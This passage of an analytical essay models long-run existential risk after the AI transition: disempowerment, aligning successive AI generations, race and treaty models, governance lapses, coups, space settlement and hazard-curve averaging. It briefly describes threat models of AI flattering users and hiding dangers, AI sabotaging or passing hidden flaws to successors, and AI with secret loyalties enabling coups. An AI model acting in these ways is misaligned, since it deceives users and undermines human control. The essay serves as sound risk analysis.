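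*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which is mainly a reply to this paper, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human by default, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The few dozen people who control the leading states and companies would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were about to lose everything, and are few enough to reach an agreement. The reply guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It would still be grim for a few people to hold all the power, and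 this could count as an existential catastrophe if it became permanent, but it is a different problem with different remedies.

Much of this dispute is about whether keeping people in charge has a one-time cost or a continuing one. In a made-up example, two groups of companies start with equal wealth. One hands everything to AI and grows by 20 percent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 18 percent. After 50 years the second group has 30 percent of the combined wealth, and after 200 years it has 3 percent. If it had instead given up a fifth of its wealth at the start and then grown as fast as the first group, its share would stay at 44 percent. An AI system that can pursue its owners' long-term interests without consulting them at every step might bring the cost close to a one-time loss. If owners must keep checking its work, the cost continues.

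The notes also include an attempt at the most convincing version of the opposing case. In that version, about twenty leading companies and several blocs of countries compete, and people increasingly choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Those who insist on the truth deploy AI less, so they control less and less of the economy. This could happen even if developers know how to build truthful systems, because customers also have to want them.

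Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The feedback in their scenarios always makes matters worse. Real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise, so a trend may stall or reverse. This is a good reason not to assume that early trends will continue at the same rate, but it doesn't imply that societies will be safe. Jedlička expects resistance to bring major social conflict, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause some of the worst disruption before such AI arrives.

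Sienicki and Sienicki judge disempowerment by whether people keep a practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, so delegating decisions isn't disempowerment in itself. Societies can monitor that ability. The notes' author suggests leaving most of the work until the problem starts to appear, since a gradual process allows time to respond and AI could help. That is sensible as long as people notice the loss while they still have the means to reverse it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that those means would weaken first.

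### Aligning each new generation

AI developers keep building new systems, and a method that works on one generation may fail on the next. Nielsen says civilisation must solve the alignment problem "over and over again". He adds that even if AI replaced humanity, the AI systems would face the same problem with their own successors.

Let pₙ be the chance that generation n causes an existential catastrophe, given that earlier generations did not. The chance of surviving N generations is

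(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

As N grows, this product stays above zero only if the risks p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … add up to a finite number (assuming that no single generation is certain to be fatal). It is the same condition that the hazard curve has to meet, with generations in place of years. Three invented cases show how much depends on it:

| Risk from each generation | Survive 10 | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 | Survive all |
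|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 10% divided by the generation's number | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0 |
| 10% at first, then halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A civilisation that starts with a 1 percent risk is safer for the first few generations than one that starts at 10 percent, but if its risk never falls, it will almost certainly not last. In the second row, the risk falls towards zero, but too slowly to change this outcome.

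Humanity's chance of survival can still be low even if the risk summed over all generations of AI systems is finite. If the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by 10 percent with each generation, humanity has a 36 percent chance of surviving every generation. If it falls by only 1 percent each time, the sum is still finite, but the chance of survival is about 1 in 29,000. So anyone who argues that aligned systems will align their successors has to show that the risk shrinks quickly.

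There is a reasonable case that risk would fall once AI systems are aligned. The AI researchers in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* are numerous and fast, and each generation is better aligned than the last, which is roughly what the halving row assumes. But each generation is also more capable, which may make its faults harder to find. A system with a subtle, unnoticed flaw may build that flaw into its successor while appearing to make progress. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* treats deliberate sabotage by AI as a separate and more familiar danger, but an unintended flaw could be passed on in the same way.

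The risk might also fall for a while and then stop falling. Suppose developers release one generation of AI systems a year and the risk never drops below 0.01 percent per generation, perhaps because somebody always skips a precaution. At that risk, which equals Ng's yearly rate, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. To meet the million-year threshold, each generation's risk would have to fall below about 1 in 1.4 million, which takes 18 halvings from a starting risk of 10 percent.

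Risk from new generations of AI would stop if AI development ended. This might eventually happen because physical limits keep the systems from improving, or because people decide that the systems they have are good enough. If there were 50 more generations and each carried a 1 percent risk, humanity would have a 61 percent chance of reaching the last one. The state risk from the systems already running and from the people who use them would remain.

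## Whether risk falls once AI is governed effectively

Rules for AI could make the AI transition less dangerous, by slowing development or forcing companies to take more care, and could also keep the residual hazard low for centuries afterwards. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, a treaty that lasts ten years might get humanity through the transition without lowering the hazard over the next thousand years.

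### Three companies racing, or one rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds competition to Gan's model of the transition. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe that any one of them causes wipes out the future profits of all three. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes cumulative hazard of at least

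Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its profits' value a company loses by getting them a month later. κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With Gan's numbers, a racing company will wait a month only if waiting removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard. A regulator who set one research share for all three companies to maximise their joint profits would wait if the month removed more than r, which is 0.0025.

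Racing companies demand so much more mainly because each hopes to win the prize by arriving first, which accounts for 0.075 of the difference. Another 0.005 comes from each company ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two. A common rule slows every company equally, so it doesn't change their odds of winning.

| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
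|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the other two | 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Restraint by one company achieves only 27 percent of what the same restraint achieves when it binds all three companies. The unlimited common rule is close to a ban, because companies would devote less than one eight-hundredth of the share to capability research that they would when racing. They would finish in 69 months only because their total compute grows almost 3,000-fold by then.

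The gap between 75 and 5.8 percent depends on several assumptions. Gan keeps the 75 percent and 18 months from the earlier scenario and assumes the speed of the race by setting competition at whatever strength makes companies spend half their compute on capability research. Gan also assumes that every company obeys the rule and that there are no foreign competitors, and keeps the earlier assumptions that safety research is productive and that the danger ends with the transition.

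How much the common rule helps also depends heavily on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan can't fit the model to a starting risk below about 11.8 percent, because companies would then use more than half their compute for capability research even without a prize to race for. The 10 percent median in AI Impacts' latest survey is below that limit, although the survey didn't ask about a race at full speed.

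AI Futures Project suggests a way to enforce a milder common rule. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. Nobody would need to decide which research counts as safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would be sharing the improvements with its competitors. In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication of all capability research would end the race by itself, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies would probably publish late and keep some work secret.

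### What the White House Accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems get fixed.

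The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but a company that missed them would face no legal consequence.

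Nothing in the accord limits how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model the race continues. The accord could still lower risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Companies would limit the drop by racing harder, using compute taken from their customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

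Gan's model leaves out one way that audits could slow development. An auditor who reports that an AI model is unsafe may persuade the company's directors to hold it back. But the directors would be acting alone, and restraint achieves least when competitors are free to carry on.

### Agreements between countries

A rule that binds only one country's companies can also fail because of foreign competition. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a rival country that starts six months behind and learns partly from the leader's work. If the leading country adopted the 69-month pace alone, the rival would overtake it after about 13.6 months. In this model, a domestic limit on monthly risk lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the transition and lets the rival catch up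 at the most dangerous stage.

Plan A is a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026, and its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. According to Gan, they reach a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* adds that the leading companies must publish their algorithms.

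An earlier proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also relies on an American-Chinese coalition and chip tracking. It would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until development could proceed without these risks, so it sets no date for restarting.

Gan asks how long a pause like Plan A's could hold. Both countries stop improving their models, but their stock of chips keeps growing, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. The rival would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it broke the agreement at the start, 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to notice cheating and restart its own programme.

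Let w be that time in months, and let m be the rate at which monitoring exposes a cheat. The chance of exposing one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

mw ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

As w shrinks, countries have to monitor more intensively, which costs more. Once w falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Gan's agreement reaches that point after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out any agreement from the start.

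Plan A's five-year pause is longer than all of these, but the dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the takeover scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the first six months, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The agreement later stops working because catch-up time shrinks as countries' stocks of chips grow, and this explanation is more robust than the date. A possible remedy is for the agreement to freeze each country's stock of chips, which would stop catch-up time from shrinking.

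Deterring cheating also takes less monitoring than reliably catching it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats has a 32 percent chance of being exposed in time. That is enough to deter a government with Gan's payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the project as giving a covert programme less than a 10 percent chance of winning in the Plan A scenario, but argues that China might join and cheat regardless, because the deal would slow America down even if the covert programme failed.

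Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter cheating. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the plan details how each side could see and destroy the other's compute but includes no procedure for making decisions together. Semafor compares the plan's politics to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside personal interest and greed.

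A successful pause may only postpone the danger. In Gan's model, if both countries pause for 24 months, the risk is 7 percent if the first country to finish the transition also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop its AI. The risk is 79 percent if the other country also has to go through the transition.

### How a protective regime enters a survival model

After the transition, humanity may depend on laws, treaties, inspections or AI systems that hold some danger down. A survival model can represent such a regime by

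r = r₀ + ℓ × f

The residual hazard is r = r₀ + ℓf, where r₀ is the yearly hazard while the regime works, ℓ is the yearly chance that the regime lapses, and f is the chance that a lapse leads to existential catastrophe before anyone restores the regime. If the regime lapses once a century on average and a tenth of lapses are fatal, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year even with r₀ at zero. This is again Stern's figure, and it gives humanity even odds of lasting about 690 years. For even odds of lasting a million years under the same assumptions, the regime could lapse only once in 144,000 years on average.

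No human institution has a record anywhere near that long. The US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences was agreed in 1972 and ended in 2002, and the one banning intermediate-range missiles took effect in 1988 and ended in 2019, so each lasted about thirty years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has lasted longer. Neither lapse led to nuclear war, so a model that treated every lapse as fatal would greatly overstate the risk.

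The value of f depends on how dangerous the world becomes without the regime and how quickly people can rebuild it. If the unprotected hazard is u a year and people restore the regime at a rate of ρ a year, then f = u/(u + ρ). With u at 1 percent a year:

| Regime lapses once in | Average time to restore it | Chance that a lapse is fatal | Hazard per year | Humanity has even odds of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
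| 100 years | 10 years | 9.1% | 0.09% | 760 years |
| 100 years | 1 year | 1.0% | 0.01% | 7,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 10 years | 9.1% | 0.0009% | 76,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 1 year | 1.0% | 0.0001% | 700,000 years |

Recovering from lapses in governance ten times faster cuts the hazard about ninefold, and making lapses a hundred times rarer cuts it a hundredfold. But even if governance lapsed only once in 10,000 years and recovered within a year, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of lasting a million years.

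A regime can also make its own failure more dangerous, for instance if AI capacity builds up unused during an agreement to slow development and then fuels a very fast transition. Forethought calls this capacity "dry tinder" and points out that it matters little to someone who thinks extinction is 99 percent likely anyway, but it matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects no sudden acceleration without the agreement. If the stored capacity raised f from 10 to 50 percent, the regime would have to lapse only a fifth as often to keep the hazard the same.

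### Whether AI could make institutions last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. Human institutions drift because their members die, their successors want different things, and later generations reinterpret the founding rules. Digital systems needn't change in these ways. An institution could store a detailed record of its aims without losing information, and could consult fresh copies of its original AI systems about new cases. It could also test its working systems against the originals and replace any that had drifted.

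Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would lower ℓ to the level very long survival requires. The argument assumes that developers can align AI systems reliably. It is also only about what is feasible, and governments might never agree to create such an institution, or might give it aims that have little to do with preventing catastrophe.

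Copying protects an institution only against faults that arise independently in each copy. If ten copies each had an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, all ten would fail in the same year about once in 10²⁰ years. But a mistake in the original design would be present in every copy, so comparing the copies would never reveal it. If the founders overlooked or misunderstood a danger, a perfectly stable institution would preserve that mistake.

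### When lasting control is the catastrophe

The same durability could keep a dictatorship in power permanently. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might first seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace those people, and the paper describes three ways this could go wrong. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

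Proposed safeguards against concentrated power include checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the strongest ones among several institutions. A single national project would work against these safeguards because it gives whoever runs it more power, though it is easier to monitor than five competing companies. One commenter on the launch of Plan A thinks a government that took superintelligence seriously would take over the AI companies.

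A permanent dictatorship can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, but a model that counts only extinction would treat it as a success, since a dictatorship might be very good at preventing engineered pandemics. Suppose that without a global regime humanity faces a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. A regime would cut this to 0.001 percent, but creating it carries a 20 percent chance of permanent tyranny:

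| Chance of avoiding catastrophe for | No regime | Regime, counting extinction only | Regime, counting tyranny too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 82% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 years | 14% | 99% | 79% |
| 10,000 years | almost 0 | 90% | 72% |

Counting tyranny adds a spike to the hazard curve when the regime takes power. In this example, accepting the regime is the better choice only for people who care about a period longer than about 112 years.

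The danger may continue after the founding, because a powerful regime remains worth seizing. If the chance of somebody turning it into a permanent tyranny were 0.05 percent each year, humanity's chance of having avoided catastrophe would fall to 50 percent about 1,360 years after a successful start. People can reduce this danger by keeping the regime's powers narrow and reversible. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe Plan A as spreading power widely and keeping the arrangement reversible. But people can also reverse a good arrangement by mistake, which raises ℓ. A regime that permanently enforced a few prohibitions and left everything else open might avoid much of this trade-off, if its guardians never used their power for anything else.

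### Settling space

Space settlement could make humanity safer without any single institution having to last, because if settlements fail independently, survivors can found new ones. Suppose each settlement faces Ng's hazard of 0.01 percent a year. A single planet with that constant hazard is certain to fail eventually. But suppose each settlement also founds a new one every 1,000 years on average. If settlements fail at a constant rate d and found new ones at a higher constant rate b, the chance that a population starting with one settlement ever dies out is d/b. With these rates it is 10 percent, so humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, even though the hazard on each world never falls.

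The result depends on the settlements' risks being independent. If some danger could destroy every settlement at once and had a one-in-a-million chance of striking each year, humanity would have an even chance of dying out within about 690,000 years, however many worlds it settled.

Thorstad objects that the settlements that would protect humanity most may come too late. Settlements within the solar system might come fairly soon, but they would protect people mainly against natural disasters. Settlements around distant stars might be far enough away to escape AI and engineered disease too, but humanity would have to survive the dangerous period first. If they took 500 years to establish and Ord's 1 in 6 risk recurred every century until then, humanity would have a 40 percent chance of surviving that long. Advanced AI might make settlement much faster, but the settlements would then come after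 the AI transition, too late to protect anyone from it.

Settling distant worlds may also create new dangers. Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that some technologies could threaten a whole galaxy, such as self-replicating machines, or physics experiments that trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. Nobody knows whether these are possible. If they are, expansion would raise the hazard rate instead of spreading the risk, because every additional settlement is another place where somebody might set off a galaxy-wide disaster. If the chance of that were one in a billion per settlement per year, a single world would have even odds of lasting 690 million years. A million worlds would have a combined hazard of 0.1 percent a year and even odds of lasting 690 years.

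Common rules would be hard to enforce across interstellar distances. If a settlement 1,000 light years away began a forbidden experiment, the news would take 1,000 years to arrive, and any response would take at least another 1,000 to get there. Stone concludes that effective governance would have to be in place before interstellar settlement begins. Each expedition would have to carry its own means of enforcement, probably AI systems that followed the same rules for millions of years without supervision.

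## Averaging over hazard curves when the right one is unknown

The hazard that remains after the AI transition could be high or almost negligible, depending on who is right about alignment, governance and space settlement. A forecaster who can't tell which has to combine the possibilities, but averaging the hazard rates and projecting the result forward makes long survival look much less likely than it should.

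Suppose the risk of catastrophe after the transition is permanently either 10 percent or 0.01 percent a century, and a forecaster gives each equal credence. The lower figure equals Ord's estimate of the risk from natural causes alone. The average, about 5 percent, is the correct risk for the first century. But if the forecaster assumes 5 percent for every later century too, humanity has only a 7.7 percent chance of lasting fifty centuries. The forecaster's own beliefs imply a 50 percent chance, because humanity would almost certainly last that long at the lower risk and almost certainly not at the higher one.

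The correct method is to average the survival curves. If w₁ and w₂ are the credences at the start, the chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t)

and the hazard rate at time t, for a civilisation that has survived until then, is

h(t) = [w₁S₁(t)h₁(t) + w₂S₂(t)h₂(t)] / [w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t)]

In *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer, Ord (2023) calls this average the effective hazard. Each rate is weighted in proportion to the probability that humanity both faces that rate and is still alive.

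| Centuries survived | Chance of lasting this long | Credence in the 10% risk, given survival | Risk in the next century | Chance of lasting this long at a constant 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 47% | 4.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 67% | 26% | 2.6% | 60% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

The third column comes from counting the survivors among a thousand hypothetical civilisations, half at each level of risk. After ten centuries, about 174 of the 500 high-risk civilisations are left, along with nearly all of the 500 low-risk ones. A survivor therefore has about a 26 percent chance of being high-risk.

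The expected duration is about 5,000 centuries, the average of 10 centuries at the higher risk and 10,000 at the lower. A constant risk of 5 percent per century would give only 20 centuries. But the median is only about 51 centuries, since the expected duration comes almost entirely from the lower-risk case. If the lower risk were 0.001 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the expected duration would be ten times longer, but the chance of lasting fifty centuries would hardly change. Ord warns that when a distribution has a long enough tail, the average can depend on durations far beyond anything in the data, and that the median is less sensitive.

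Recalculating the average hazard rate at each date doesn't fix the problem unless the forecaster also updates the weights. The three invented curves from the discussion of survival models all start at 0.1 percent a year. One stays constant, one shrinks as 1/(1 + t/100), with t in years, and one halves every century. With equal credence in each, humanity has a 50 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 29 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If the forecaster instead averages the three rates at every date with fixed weights, these chances fall to 2.9 percent and zero, because the constant hazard keeps a third of the weight long after it would probably have ended any civilisation that faced it.

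### A falling estimate without falling danger

In the two-curve example, the estimated risk per century falls from 5 percent to 0.01 percent, although neither of the possible risks changes, because the forecaster is learning which world humanity is in. In the dangerous world, people who have survived fifty centuries still face a 10 percent risk in the next. Ord compares this to a radioactive particle with an unknown half-life. The longer the particle lasts, the longer we should expect it to go on lasting, even though it has not become more stable.

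The same thing happens with a continuous range of possible rates. If every constant rate from zero up to some maximum K is equally likely, the chance of surviving to time t is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

and the effective hazard approaches 1/t. Suppose K is 0.2 percent a year, so that the average is Stern's 0.1 percent. Humanity then has a 5 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, compared with 0.005 percent if the rate is certainly 0.1 percent. By then the effective hazard has fallen to 0.01 percent a year. But 1/t falls too slowly to give humanity any chance of surviving indefinitely. For that, the forecaster needs some credence in a hazard that really does fall fast enough.

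The estimated hazard can fall even if the forecaster knows that the danger is rising. Ord considers hazards of the form kt^β, where β is known and k could be anything from zero to K. With β = 1, the hazard in every possible world rises in proportion to time, yet the effective hazard falls, approaching 2/t. This happens because longer survival makes high values of k less likely, which lowers the average hazard faster than the growth over time raises it. The effective hazard doesn't keep falling toward zero if the hazard in each world grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age. Nor does it in the long run if k can't be arbitrarily close to zero, which is why the effective hazard in the two-curve example levels off at 0.01 percent.

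Economists and biologists found the same pattern in discounting. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used uncertainty about a constant hazard to explain why people discount rewards as if the hazard fell as the delay grew. Martin Weitzman showed in the same year that uncertainty about a constant discount rate can make the effective rate decline. If we give equal credence to two rates used in climate economics, Stern's 0.1 percent a year and Ng's 0.01 percent, people living in 10,000 years get 18 percent of the weight of people alive today. Discounting at the average of the two rates gives them 0.4 percent.

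*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes the mistake of treating the annual risk of nuclear war as fixed. At a fixed 5 percent a year, the world has a 0.6 percent chance of avoiding such a war for a century. A forecaster who starts at 5 percent but lowers the estimate as peaceful years go by should put that chance at 17 percent. With more realistic inputs, the chance of war within the century is 76 percent at a fixed rate and 57 percent with updating. The updating model still assumes that the true rate never changes, so a commenter on the post cautions against using it over long periods.

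Someone who knew only when civilisations ended could not distinguish a real fall in danger from this kind of sorting. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports the same ambiguity in tests of AI systems. Success rates on tasks of different lengths suggest that a system becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, but tasks that differ in difficulty and each have a constant hazard could produce the same rates. Repeating the tasks helps to distinguish these explanations. If each hazard is constant and difficulty doesn't depend on length, two runs of the same one-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, they should both succeed less often than that. Humanity gets only one run, so evidence for a real fall in danger has to come from what would cause it, such as better defences against disease or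 a reliable way of aligning new AI systems.

### What a few safe decades can show

Bayes' rule gives the speed of learning. After t years without a catastrophe, the odds of the dangerous curve against the safe one are

(w₁/w₂) × S₁(t)/S₂(t)

The next table again starts from equal credence, with 0.01 percent a century as the safe alternative.

| Higher risk under consideration | Credence in it after 30 safe years | Safe years needed to reduce it to 5% |
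|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 18% | 57 |
| 1% a year | 43% | 290 |
| 10% a century | 49.2% | 2,800 |
| 1% a century | 49.9% | 30,000 |

Thirty years without a catastrophe after the AI transition would be good evidence against a hazard of 5 percent a year, which would probably have caused one by then, but would hardly change the credence in a hazard of 10 percent a century. Ruling out a residual hazard of 1 percent a century would take some 30,000 years of survival, and even that hazard would give humanity a less than even chance of lasting 10,000 years.

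Surviving the transition could be more informative. Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to residual risks of 10 percent and 0.01 percent a century, but thinks the transition is also more dangerous in the high-risk worlds, with q at 50 percent instead of 5 percent. Surviving it lowers the credence in the high-risk worlds from 50 to 34 percent, about as much as six safe centuries would. The transition provides this evidence about the residual risk only if the forecaster already believes the two risks are correlated, perhaps because both depend on how hard alignment is.

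All this assumes that people can treat their own survival as evidence. Whether they can is disputed, and the survivorship bias that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for is part of that dispute. In 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the histories that nobody could have survived to observe, and argued that ignoring them leads people to underestimate the risk. In an earlier paper, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that if intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival for that long can't rule out with 99 percent confidence that disasters typically sterilise a cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years.

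Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence. Someone who survives several rounds of Russian roulette has reason to suspect the gun is empty, even though they would not be alive to notice if they had lost.

Thomas accepts that a survivor's record of past disasters, taken alone, makes them look rarer than they are. Suppose a type of disaster has a 10 percent chance of ending all life each time it strikes, and the record contains nine. Histories with more disasters are less likely to leave survivors, so survivors' records contain on average only nine tenths as many disasters as the true rate would produce. A survivor who corrects for this would take nine recorded disasters as evidence of a true rate of ten over that period. But survival is also less likely at a rate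 of ten than at a rate of nine. If the disasters strike at random and independently, correcting for this second effect as well brings the best estimate back to exactly nine. Thomas argues that the researchers who worry about the anthropic shadow have concentrated on the first effect and neglected the second.

Thomas's argument is persuasive to someone who counts survival as evidence, but less so to someone who thinks we should take it for granted because otherwise nobody would be around to ask the question. The dispute matters for estimates of natural risk, which rely on a record of 200,000 years or more, but very little for the residual hazard after AI. If Thomas is right, the forecaster's credence in the 10 percent risk falls from 50 to 49.2 percent after thirty safe years. If survival is no evidence, it stays at 50 percent.

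### How much the result depends on the model

Two curves are a convenient simplification. Sepulveda-Jimenez, in a single-author preprint, compares more elaborate models of the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The preprint uses three structures:

1. A time of perils model.
2. A model in which civilisation moves between phases at random, while several causes of collapse compete to happen first.
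3. A causal model in which the hazard depends on how AI-style technological capability and governance develop over time.

The models start from a prior in which the hazard rates are correlated, so if one danger is worse than expected, the others probably are too. For natural causes, Sepulveda-Jimenez uses the bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's survival, and calls this the only rate with an empirical basis. The models then incorporate forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

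The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years ranges from about 0.01, in a case labelled "post-alignment", to about 0.49, in a version of the causal model. This spread is wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of it to the choice of model structure and concludes that a single figure for long-run existential risk mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions about the shape of the hazard curve.

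That conclusion is plausible, because forecasts for 2100 cover less than a tenth of the period and the rest comes from the models. But the two ends of the range may not be estimates of quite the same quantity. If "post-alignment" means that the model assumes alignment has already succeeded, part of the gap comes from that assumption and would remain even if everyone agreed on the structure. The range of 0.01 to 0.49 is also not a confidence interval, because the three structures are not a representative sample of all the possible ones, and a fourth could give a result outside the range.

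The forecasts are also about extinction, while the models predict unrecoverable collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez adds a parameter, κ, to link the two, and finds that the data barely change the initial estimate of κ. So even the first decades of the curve depend on an assumption about how often collapse happens without extinction.

The preprint reports that its calculations converged properly, but convergence only checks the computation and can't show that any of the three structures is right. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues more broadly that a reasoner with unlimited computing power could average over every model that fits the past, but could not create the missing data needed to tell those models apart.

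A forecaster can still combine the models by giving each a weight. If the two extreme results were exact probabilities, equal weights would give a 25 percent chance of collapse within 1,000 years, and a weight of 90 percent on the lower one would give about 6 percent. In practice, the forecaster should average the models' mean probabilities, not their medians, because a median may not reflect a small chance that the risk is much higher. A model that gives 90 percent credence to a 1 percent risk and 10 percent credence to a 50 percent risk has a median of 1 percent but implies a 5.9 percent chance of collapse.

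## How the hazard curve changes the value of preventing catastrophe

Preventing a catastrophe this century is worth far more if humanity would then last a million years than if something else would end it a few centuries later. The value of prevention depends on the hazard curve after the danger as well as on the danger itself. Many philosophers argue that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today. Thorstad argues that a very high current risk usually weakens this case, although its proponents often claim that risk is very high now and believe that this supports their view.

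### When risk stays the same

Thorstad uses a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing has any value. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk of catastrophe stays at 20 percent a century, and 999 if it stays at 0.1 percent.

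Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they were. The value of the cut follows in three steps:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving it secures this century's value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r.
3. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r, which is fv.

The level of risk cancels out. A higher risk gives people more chance of averting a catastrophe, but it also shortens the future they would save, by exactly the same factor:

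| Risk in every century | Gain in survival from a 10% cut this century | Value of surviving this century | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500v | 0.1v |

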